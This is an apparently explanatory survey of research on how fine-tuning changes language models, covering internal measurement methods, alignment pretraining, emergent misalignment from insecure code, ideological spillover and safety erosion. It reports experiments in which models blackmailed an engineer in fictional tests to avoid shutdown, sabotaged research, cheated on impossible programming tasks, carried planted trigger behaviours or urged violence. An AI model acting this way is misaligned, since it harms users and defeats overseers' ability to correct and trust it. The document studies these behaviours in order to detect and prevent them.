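The theorem applies to a model fitted to all three datasets at once. Real training uses them one after another, and recent data can have far more influence than its size suggests. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as the main theoretical limitation.

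The first of two kinds of experiment tested whether an earlier checkpoint learns to imitate a later one more easily than the reverse. Llama models that had only been pretrained were fine-tuned on three equal portions of a dataset, and a checkpoint was saved after each portion. Imitating the earlier checkpoint gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was less than 0.001 in two of them. For Llama 2 7B on a set of general instructions, for example, the loss was 0.159 when imitating the earlier checkpoint and 0.202 when imitating the later one. The loss also depends on how predictable the imitated answers are, so the result could partly be due to earlier checkpoints writing more predictable text.

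In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues looked for an effect they call rebound. They trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on smaller amounts of negative text. The models with the most positive training lost their positive tone fastest at first, and then the decline slowed. The same pattern appeared with safe and unsafe conversations. Among versions of Qwen with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was faster in larger models. It was also faster in checkpoints of one small model that had seen more pretraining data.

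This doesn't show a pull towards pretraining, because the new data pushed the models in the opposite direction from the old data. Ren and Sutherland's formula from the last section predicts a fast initial drop even without elasticity, because a model that has become very positive makes a large error on a negative review, and the change slows as the error shrinks. A better test would use neutral data and check whether the answers came to resemble the pretrained-only model's in particular. Qi and colleagues' summarising experiment used neutral data, and Llama's safety did decline. But harmful answers could become more common if only the refusal mechanism were damaged and the rest of the assistant's behaviour stayed intact.

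### Four measurements inside the model

Two models can give the same answer through different internal computations, and a tester can ask them only a limited number of questions. Several recent methods therefore compare the computations directly. All require access to the weights, and most require the earlier model as well as the fine-tuned one.

**TuCo**, short for tuning contribution, estimates how much of the computation behind a single response comes from fine-tuning. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds its output to a running total. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, start with the fine-tuned model's running total at a given layer and feed it to that layer in both the fine-tuned and the pretrained-only model. They count the pretrained layer's output as the pretraining part, and the difference between the two outputs as the fine-tuning part. After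 adding up each part over all the layers, at the last token of the prompt, they calculate

TuCo = size of fine-tuning part ÷ (size of pretraining part + size of fine-tuning part)

If the sizes are 1 and 3, TuCo is 1 ÷ (3 + 1), or 25%.

To check TuCo, the researchers compared its values on web page excerpts and on conversations between people and assistants. For eight of nine models, a randomly chosen conversation had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen web excerpt at least 89% of the time, and for the ninth, 63% of the time. They also scaled the fine-tuning part up or down while the models ran. Increasing it by 25% in Llama 2 13B Chat raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%, so the fine-tuning part evidently affects opinions as well as chat format.

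The broadband company could use the same arithmetic to compare its bot with the assistant it started from. A low value for the question about the father's car would suggest that the support chats contributed little to how the bot processed that question. But TuCo measures only the size of fine-tuning's contribution, not its content. A large contribution might reflect the agents' courtesy or their dishonesty, and a small one might be just enough to change the first word of the reply. TuCo can also rise while the difference between the two models' outputs shrinks. As Nuti and colleagues put more examples of refusals before a harmless question, the models' final internal states at first became more alike while TuCo rose.

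**The Activation Difference Lens** looks for traces of the fine-tuning data in how a model processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each text, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences at each position. They translated these averages into words by inserting them into the model to see which tokens it predicted, and by adding them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered an unrelated request.

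Minder and colleagues studied an assistant that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The predicted tokens included "stocks" and "investments". When they added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling your returns. Across the 33 narrowly fine-tuned models they tested, an AI agent with these results and up to five chances to question the models identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it succeeded in 39%, even with 50 chances. The traces remained readable when they compared the fine-tuned models with the pretrained-only model, although that difference also included all of the assistant training.

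For the broadband company, finding "delay" or "cancel" in the activations for a web page about gardening would show that the training data had affected the processing of unrelated text, but not that the bot's advice about gardening had changed. Finding no trace would be even harder to interpret, because Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of broad chat training, which changes a model's answers on almost everything. They think the traces come from overfitting to data on a single theme. Adding one unrelated web text for every ten training documents greatly reduced the traces.

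**Comparing sparse-autoencoder features** is an attempt to identify which concepts fine-tuning has changed. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that breaks each activation into a few active features from a very large dictionary. Many features correspond roughly to nameable concepts, such as computer code or an apology. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, which was already an assistant, on logical inference, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Chopra then passed activations from before and after fine-tuning through the same fixed autoencoder and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

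The raw activations looked almost unchanged, with similarities of at least 0.96 for every task. In a late layer, however, the similarity of the features fell to 0.56 for the copy trained on logical inference and to 0.71 for those trained on arithmetic and refusals. Chopra also reports changes in features with no obvious connection to the task. In the late layer of the logical inference model, four of the ten features that switched on or off most were code features, although the training data contained no code.

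The contrast between 0.96 and 0.56 is less dramatic than it looks, because two vectors with a similarity of 0.96 are 16 degrees apart, which is a lot in a network that depends on small differences. Features also have thresholds, so a small shift in a vector can turn many of them on or off. Chopra didn't compare the result with random changes of the same size, which would show how much of the drop any change that large would cause.

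The measurements also used new examples of the trained tasks, so they aren't evidence about topics outside the fine-tuning data. The company could run the same comparison on questions about families or medicines. If a feature that normally responds to deception became active on the question about the father's car, that would be a good reason to test the bot's honesty on family questions. A feature's label is only approximate, so the company would still have to read the bot's answers.

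**Activation-matched fine-tuning** can point to topics that a tester hadn't thought of. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a copy of a trusted public model to reproduce the activations of the model they're investigating on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. They then give the copy and the investigated model 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects and measure the remaining gap between their activations. An unusually large gap on a topic means that the investigated model does something there that the copy couldn't learn from ordinary conversation.

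The method worked well on eight models with planted behaviours that only certain prompts set off. One model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter, which shouldn't have set off the behaviour, still produced a gap six standard deviations above normal. So an internal difference can extend to related topics where the answers haven't changed. Results were weaker for two Chinese models on sensitive political subjects. The gap was 5.0 standard deviations for Qwen2.5 7B but only 0.9 for DeepSeek 7B. Only 5% of ordinary prompts score above 1.6.

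Haselhorst and colleagues caution that such a gap can't show that anyone intended the behaviour, and that two assistants from different developers will differ on sensitive requests anyway. They tested only models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also read the activations before the answer starts, so they could miss a change that appears only later in the reply.

The company could train a copy of its original assistant to match the finished bot in ordinary conversation, then look for topics where the two still differ. If they differed a lot on questions about elderly relatives, the company could test the bot on those next. But the copy would also learn any faults the bot shows in ordinary conversation, so this method can detect only changes confined to particular topics and would miss a slight drop in honesty across all of them.

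## Do tendencies set before fine-tuning survive it?

To test whether tendencies survive fine-tuning, researchers can make several starting models that differ in one known way, fine-tune them identically, and check whether they still differ. Researchers have mostly done this with pretrained-only models, so in most of the experiments below, "fine-tuning" means the post-training that turns such a model into an assistant.

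### Four models with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. The baseline model got ordinary web text. The filtered model got the same text with most documents about AI removed. The other two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of their training data, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI takes a misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers, in one model's documents and an aligned action in the other's. Tice and colleagues call this approach to shaping a model "alignment pretraining."

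The models answered 4,174 two-option questions. The synthetic documents were based on 2,671 of these, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. On those 2,671 questions, the baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on aligned-AI documents chose it 9% of the time. On the remaining questions, which had no documents based on them, the rates were 40% and 6%. The documents therefore taught the model more than the answers to particular questions, although all the questions share a format and deal with similar risks.

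All four models then went through the same SFT and preference training on data from Olmo 3. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices on the questions that had matching documents.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After, no role in the prompt | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
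| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

Before post-training, the gap between the baseline model and the one trained with aligned-AI documents was 36 percentage points. After post-training, 61% of that gap remained when the prompt gave the model no role, and 68% remained with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. A third prompt, which describes the model only as an AI assistant, probably gives the fairest comparison, because the prompt used before post-training also described it only as an AI. With that third prompt, the rates were 41% and 12%, so about 80% of the gap survived.

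This was a mild test because the safety examples in the Olmo 3 data mostly concern misuse and rarely cover the topic of the questions. A model can learn to refuse a request for a bomb recipe without learning whether to obey a shutdown order. Tice and colleagues attribute the slight rise, from 9% to 13%, in the model with aligned-AI documents to this mismatch. The result is good evidence that a model keeps its earlier tendencies on a topic that fine-tuning didn't cover, but it doesn't show whether a bad tendency would survive safety training aimed at it.

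The model trained on misaligned-AI documents started out worse than the baseline but ended up better, at 27% against the baseline's 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress. But the post-training wasn't aimed at this behaviour, and the model's rate had already begun falling during midtraining, when the proportion of misaligned-AI documents was unchanged. They have no explanation for that fall. They trained only one model per recipe, at about $35,000 each, so chance may have played a part.

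A model that saw added misaligned-AI documents only in the last billion tokens before post-training kept its bad tendency afterwards. It chose the misaligned action 74% of the time before post-training and 46% after, still well above the baseline's 35%. So a developer can't rank pretrained-only models by their misalignment and expect the same order after post-training.

### When fine-tuning data touch the topic

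In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) hypothesize that a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation, which would explain much of this. They wanted to explain why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In these tests the model acted through software tools, whereas nearly all of its safety training had been ordinary chat. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the model had moved away from its safety-trained character and towards the AIs of science fiction. But a new name might also just weaken the safety training, so the result doesn't show what took its place.

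Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how much coverage it takes to override an earlier tendency. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. They trained some pretrained-only models on documents about clerks who follow a charter for sharing out the work fairly, and others on documents about clerks who always pick the cheapest crew. After some general instruction training, they fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show what to do when the two rules conflicted.

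When the charter and the lowest cost favored different crews, the model's choice depended largely on the earlier documents. The largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been given the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had been given the other documents. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The model with the charter documents now followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a tester who only asked about its principles would have missed the change.

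If real post-training works the same way, a few hundred examples on a topic can remove a tendency from pretraining that survived millions of examples on other topics. However, the task was artificial, and the researchers built the 164 examples to conflict directly with the charter. Nothing else in the model's training supported a rule about imaginary ships, whereas real pretraining data contain many kinds of text about honesty.

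### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result for alignment pretraining. OpenAI made three copies of a pretrained-only model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers). It trained one copy on Tice and colleagues' aligned-AI documents, another on their misaligned-AI documents, and the third on neither. All three then had the same reasoning training, with no safety data.

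| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 5.5 billion tokens, throughout training | 340 million tokens, after pretraining |
| Later training | SFT and preference training, with safety data about misuse | SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning, with no safety data |
| Tests | Two-option questions and a personality test | The same two-option questions, plus chat and agentic tests |
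| Reasoning before answering | No | Yes |

On the two-option questions, the three models ranked as expected, with the one trained on aligned-AI documents scoring best and the one trained on misaligned-AI documents scoring worst. All three scored much higher than the models Tice and colleagues tested. The differences between them were smaller than in that study, and smaller still on the questions without matching documents.

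The seven chat tests were further from the documents. One measured how often the model broke OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and another used real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to draw deceptive replies. On five of the seven, the model with aligned-AI documents scored about the same as the model with misaligned-AI documents. The aligned-AI model did better on a blackmail scenario and worse on a benchmark of hard decisions affecting people's well-being. In the agentic tests, where a model might secretly break rules or cheat on an impossible programming task, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

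Both sets of documents left the model at least as aligned as the untreated copy on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI alignment, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent to the model. This might also help explain why Tice and colleagues' misaligned-AI documents improved their model.

### Why the two results differ

Model size is unlikely to be the main reason. Baines and colleagues got a strong effect at 110 billion parameters, as long as the fine-tuning data did not address the conflict. Their smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, showed no effect. Kutasov and colleagues also improved the behaviour of models in Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet classes by training them on documents before SFT.

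OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they may have used too few documents. But when Tice and colleagues added only 500 million tokens of documents about aligned AI at the end of pretraining, misaligned choices after post-training fell from 35% to 15%. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, which isn't much less, though they were probably a smaller share of the model's total training data.

The evidence on timing is mixed. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, spreading documents throughout training worked slightly better after post-training than adding them at the end (13% against 15%), but it took eleven times as many documents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* made a cleaner comparison by adding the same short first-person moral reflections on web documents either throughout pretraining or only near the end. After identical post-training, the 3-billion-parameter model given reflections throughout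 chose the risky action in unfamiliar dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often. Adding them only near the end gave no improvement over ordinary pretraining. However, the early reflections helped only if the SFT answers were in the same style, which the paper describes as binding the assistant to the character from pretraining.

Introducing safety material as early as possible in pretraining isn't always best. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares 1.7-billion-parameter models that began to receive such material at different points, including examples of refusals and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger. With ordinary sampling, the assistants were safest when this material was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. With a search method that discards replies likely to turn harmful, starting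 at the beginning worked best. Models that started later also saw less safety material, so timing wasn't the only difference between them.

Reinforcement learning may have weakened the effect of OpenAI's documents. In one of Baines and colleagues' comparisons, charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after SFT, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning in which the model answered without reasoning. Both methods used assignments where the charter and the price favoured the same crew. When a model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew. But reinforcement learning doesn't always remove earlier tendencies, since OpenAI's three models kept their order on the two-option questions. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents also persisted through reinforcement learning, although they had chosen training tasks that rewarded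 harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in maths and code.

The closeness of the tests to the documents seems to me the wrong thing to leave out of any explanation.

The differences OpenAI found shrank on the questions without matching documents and mostly vanished on the chat and agentic tests. Tice and colleagues saw something similar in their own models. Before post-training, the aligned-AI documents had lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a personality test, but post-training removed most of that effect. Stories about kind and loyal AIs also had far less effect on answers to the two-option questions than documents written around those questions. A reader commenting on Tice and colleagues' announcement guessed that much of the headline effect came from the similarity between the documents and the questions.

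Different documents can have a wider effect. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, along with fictional stories that explain an AI's reasons for acting well. None of them targeted blackmail, but together they cut the blackmail rate in the fictional tests from 65% to 19%. Blackmail was also the only chat test on which OpenAI's aligned-AI documents led to better results than the misaligned-AI ones. Training on a character's reasons may carry over to new situations better than training on its choices alone. Nobody has varied the documents, their timing and the later training one at a time on the same large model, so their relative importance remains uncertain.

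### What the Gemini comparison can and can't separate

Production models go through several stages after SFT, and these could also change what a model inherited. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes an experiment without those stages. The researchers trained the pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on only Gemini's SFT data, then compared them with the production models on alignment dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task with an incentive to cheat. They also ran automated checks on answers to 50,000 real user prompts. The SFT-only and production models scored about the same on all of these.

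The production models had extra training but scored about the same, so that training evidently changed little on these measures. But both versions had the same pretraining and SFT, so comparing them can't show how much each of those stages contributed. Suppose both versions refuse 95% of harmful requests. The pretrained-only model might have refused 10% of them, in which case SFT accounts for most of the refusals, or 90%, in which case SFT added very few. A reader asked Google DeepMind for this breakdown. The post's title attributes the result to SFT, while the more careful wording in its text attributes it to pretraining and SFT together.

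Testing the pretrained-only model would help, but SFT might affect another model differently. A stronger experiment would fine-tune several pretrained-only models with different tendencies on Gemini's SFT data, much as Tice and colleagues did with the Olmo 3 data. SFT can change behavior that its examples don't cover. Another Google DeepMind project, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, reports that chat fine-tuning gave Gemini 3 Flash traits that held up well outside the training data.

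Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed smaller models through SFT and preference training. They asked 550 questions on 11 contested subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the issue. SFT changed the answers quickly. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, its neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, it became more supportive. These shifts matched the datasets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

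Preference training on two popular datasets then moved the answers much less. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers differed in style but took a similar stance, so the training barely favoured one stance over another. Bhatia and colleagues call the resulting changes minimal, which slightly understates them, because support for action on climate change rose by 27 points in one case. When they built pairs with opposite stances, one common method, DPO, raised support for immigration by 53 points. Another, PPO, changed almost nothing, probably because it penalises movement away from the starting model.

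Preference training starts from the model that SFT produced, and that model's stances mostly survived when the new data didn't challenge them. This fits Baines and colleagues' finding about data that doesn't address a topic. But Bhatia and colleagues set aside what the models had learned in pretraining, and WildChat and Alpaca both contain examples on the contested subjects. Their results therefore don't show how much of an assistant's stance on an uncovered subject comes from pretraining.

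### Fine-tuning an assistant again

The broadband company starts from a finished assistant, so it needs to know whether tendencies survive another round of training. Tice and colleagues trained their assistants further on about 1.9 million conversations containing Python code and multiple-choice questions, with no safety material. The rate of misaligned choices stayed close to its level at the end of post-training, whatever text about AI the model had been trained on earlier. They found no sign of the drift back towards the pretrained-only model that would be expected from elasticity.

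Refusals are more fragile. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* fine-tuned its assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples, and their compliance with direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Early moral reflections gave no clear protection. The models also made worse choices in moral dilemmas, but those with early reflections still chose better than the others. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored both refusals and choices. Sam and colleagues fine-tuned their assistants on school mathematics and found that safety held up best in models trained on safety material from the start of pretraining or from 20% of the way through.

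A company that fine-tunes on harmless data could therefore end up with a bot that makes the same choices in a dilemma as before but is much more likely to help with something dangerous, so it would have to test for both. Good pretraining may also help little if the fine-tuning data are harmful. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on documents about aligned AI did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly unsafe examples.

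## When does fine-tuning change answers on topics it never mentions?

In the last section's experiments, earlier tendencies often survived unrelated fine-tuning. But it is hard to tell from a dataset which topics it will affect. Nearly all the experiments below start with a fully trained assistant, as the broadband company does.

### Insecure code

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated topics. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment. For instance, one function that copied a file also gave every user of the computer permission to alter the copy.

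The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o never did. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, the fine-tuned model suggested a hitman. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect almost disappeared in weaker models.

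These rates depend heavily on the questions. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, a referee noted that misalignment was much lower on a second set of questions, which the researchers had registered in advance. On those questions, every model in the first submitted version except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers around 3% of the time or less.

In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not cause misaligned answers on other topics, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues infer that the model generalises the intent implied by the data, which is malicious when an assistant inserts flaws into someone's code without telling them, but not when it supplies them for a class. The referee suggested instead that the mention of a class is a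 strong, harmless cue that keeps the new behaviour tied to its context. On either reading, identical answers had different effects on uncovered topics because the requests were different, so anyone checking a dataset has to read the requests and answers together.

### Harmless answers with a slant

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) measured how fine-tuning a model on a couple of hundred well-written answers that happen to share a point of view affects its answers on topics the training data never mentions. They call the effect ideological generalisation. Many companies would train a model on such data, though few would knowingly train one on insecure code.

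Their main datasets share the same 200 questions about economics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered each question from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective, in dry academic prose, under instructions that ruled out any mention of parties or politicians. The answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. They then asked all the copies about ten subjects outside economics, such as criminal justice and medicine, and about eight everyday matters, such as food and holidays. A second model scored each answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). For a question p and a dimension k, the shift is

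Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, starting model)

where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers. On criminal justice, for example, the starting model averaged about 0.65 and the right-trained copy about 0.33, a shift of −0.32.

Breadth is the range of categories in which the average shift differs significantly from zero. Amplification is how much more fine-tuning shifts the answers than a prompt with a few of the training examples does.

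| Category | Right-leaning data | Left-leaning data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average of the ten subjects | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Everyday: work and education | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| Everyday: leisure | −0.05 | +0.13 | +0.01 |
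| Control: hobbies, games, practical skills | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

The right-trained and left-trained copies shifted significantly on all ten subjects, and on nearly all the everyday ones. The questions were identical, so the slant of the answers is the obvious cause. Three judges from other model families found almost the same pattern of shifts, and so did a forced-choice test that needed no judge. In that test, the starting model picked the left-leaning option 70% of the time, the right-trained copy 42% and the left-trained copy 86%. The reported confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for chance differences between training runs.

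Answers to the control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, shifted by close to zero, though the left-trained copy's shift was still statistically significant. The researchers also asked about physical directions. Right-trained copies chose "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" a little more often than the starting model did, but none of the copies changed its preference between east and west. When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in a chatbot's usual tone, answers on the ten subjects still shifted by −0.13 on average, while answers in four of the eight everyday categories no longer shifted.

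The balanced copy is harder to interpret. It ended up to the right of the starting model, GPT-4.1, on all ten subjects. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1, but the shift could also come from learning to be even-handed. GPT-4.1 started left of centre on these subjects, at about 0.58, so a model that had become even-handed would move right, towards 0.5. It would not move on everyday questions, where GPT-4.1 was already near 0.5, and the results roughly fit this pattern. If the balanced copy is the right point of comparison, the right-leaning slant accounts for a shift of about −0.15 and the left-leaning slant for about +0.25.

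The comparison with balanced data matters more for Gemma 3 12B, the open model used to repeat the experiment. Right-leaning data moved its answers by −0.04 and left-leaning data by +0.09, but balanced data moved them by −0.06. On this measure, only the left-leaning result clearly reflects the data's slant, though the right-trained copy did differ from the balanced one on the forced-choice test.

**Realistic data.** Because economics essays are unusual training data, the researchers also built datasets that a business might use. Training on 62 questions about topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts produced average shifts of −0.13 and +0.15. Training on fifty answers about workplace policy moved the model's answers left by 0.15. These answers were written in the style of a human-resources consultant and tended to attribute individual complaints to systemic causes. To test text that no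 language model had written, the researchers also trained on explainers published by think tanks. The shifts were −0.07 and +0.11, but this material was openly political and overlapped with some of the test subjects.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers that favoured country music also changed its political answers. The 100 conversational answers in the training data mentioned no parties, politicians or policies. The fine-tuned model then responded to the 38 policy statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government tool that matches voters with parties. It agreed 89% with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament, compared with 24% for the original model. The training data never stated the association between country music and conservative politics, which GPT-4.1 had presumably learned in its earlier training.

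Another experiment looked at tone, using answers to 100 questions about food safety. One version of the answers was scientifically accurate but written like a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. Training on that version made GPT-4.1 less willing to push back when users described dangerous delusions, lowering its score for doing so from 0.74 to 0.58. Its answers about health moved 0.48 towards the credulous end of a scale from scientific to credulous. Its answers to control questions about hobbies also moved 0.27 in that direction, so the scale probably measures the magazine's voice as well as real credulity.

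To measure amplification, Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting. They put five training examples into GPT-4.1's system prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. On new economics questions, the prompted results were close to the fine-tuned ones (−0.21 against −0.26 for the right-leaning examples, and +0.17 against +0.24 for the left-leaning ones). On the ten other subjects, the left-leaning prompt moved answers by roughly 0.15, about three-quarters as far as fine-tuning. The right-leaning prompt moved them by about 0.01, compared with 0.20 for fine-tuning.

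The researchers recommend this kind of prompt as a quick preview of which way fine-tuning will push a model. But the prompt with right-leaning examples moved answers on criminal justice slightly to the left, so it would have been a poor guide to fine-tuning on the right-leaning data. The researchers warn that fine-tuning can shift answers on a subject even when prompting does not. The prompt also contained only five examples, while fine-tuning used 200 and showed the model each one four times, so part of the amplification may come from the quantity of data.

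**Mixing in neutral data.** They then added 200 everyday and programming questions, with GPT-4.1's own answers, to each set of 200 economics questions. The left-trained copy's average shift halved to 0.10 but stayed significant on all ten subjects. The right-trained copy's shift almost vanished, at −0.02, and was significant only for the environment and science. They suggest that dilution weakens training data more when the data oppose the model's existing lean. But Kaczér and colleagues removed most of the broad misalignment from their medical experiment with only 5% harmless data, so the amount of neutral data needed seems to vary widely from case to case.

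### Good advice in the wrong place

The training answers in Graham and colleagues' study had a slant that spread to almost everything. Fine-tuning can also cause errors when each training answer is right for its question, because the model may apply the same answer where it is wrong. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) call this context confusion in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They trained models on questions about livestock, where selecting animals by sex is ordinary practice, and then asked about choosing between people. They also trained models on a dataset that recommended keeping and sharing data in settings such as open research, and then asked about things like the personal data of an app's users.

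They fine-tuned four open assistants with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, using about 1,000 examples for each dataset.

| Test topic | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety, Qwen models | 6.3–6.9% | 17.0–18.3% |
| Physical safety, Llama models | 20.9–25.8% | 27.2–31.4% |

The physical-safety models had learned from factual descriptions of risky acts, such as animals jumping off cliffs.

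The misalignment was narrow. No model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time on the eight questions from the insecure-code experiments. Training on livestock raised the share of misaligned answers about privacy to at most 8.9%. A company that ran only a general alignment test would probably have passed all of these models.

However, the high rates come from a worst-case test. A language model wrote each test question as a counterpart to a training example, with similar wording, and another model then made the questions harder. Rewording the questions in the privacy test lowered the rates, but not to their starting level. Bakman and colleagues also looked for the effect in data that wasn't designed to cause it. They searched Dolly, a popular set of instructions, and found 391 questions about choosing between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat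 tyre. Models trained on these were more willing to say which groups of job applicants to avoid than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples. The effect can therefore occur with ordinary data, but how often it does is unknown.

General safety data didn't reliably help. In the privacy experiment, misalignment stayed high even when the researchers added four safety examples for every training example. Adding fifty good answers about privacy brought it back to the starting rate. Fifty examples are easy to add, but the developer has to know which topic they should cover.

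The researchers traced the confusion to the starting models' internal representations, in which a training question and a test question were almost as similar as two training questions. When the researchers reduced this similarity during fine-tuning, misalignment fell substantially in most cases, although the models learned the training answers slightly less well. This fits the second section's account of similarity and explains why fine-tuning damaged answers on particular topics. The activation directions that corresponded to misalignment were also nearly unrelated across the three datasets, so the models had apparently not become generally worse.

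### Erosion

In all the cases so far, the new answers resemble the fine-tuning data in some way, which makes them spillover. Erosion shows up mainly as more help with harmful requests, whatever the fine-tuning data contain. Either can occur without the other. Betley and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned to stop refusing. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, yet gave malicious answers to innocent ones. The models trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but didn't show the same broad misalignment.

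Ordinary fine-tuning often erodes a model's alignment, but not always. Llama and Gemma gave contrasting results in Qi and colleagues' experiment, and *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* reported mixed scores.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on about 14,600 general instructions from Dolly or from Alpaca, a similar dataset, after earlier researchers had removed the questions about safety. Both models then fulfilled more of a benchmark's 440 unsafe requests, whichever dataset they had learned from. After four passes through Dolly, the harmfulness score of one of the models, Llama, ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the random seed. When they instead fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the training questions, its harmfulness ended up only slightly above where it started. They conclude that the damage comes from the newness of the answers rather than the mechanics of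 fine-tuning.

Their links suggest that these models had no assistant training, which would allow another explanation. A pretrained-only model often rambles in reply to a request, and rambling doesn't help anyone commit a crime. Training on human-written answers would teach the model to respond properly to any request, including unsafe ones, while training on its own rambling would not. The experiment needs repeating on a finished assistant before anyone relies on it as evidence about erosion.

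Datasets with opposite slants can be used to tell erosion and spillover apart. A change that reverses with the slant is spillover, while one that appears with either slant must come from something the datasets share, such as their format, or from fine-tuning itself. Graham and colleagues have figures for this comparison because they also gave their models 85 leading prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views and 85 designed to draw out extreme left-wing ones.

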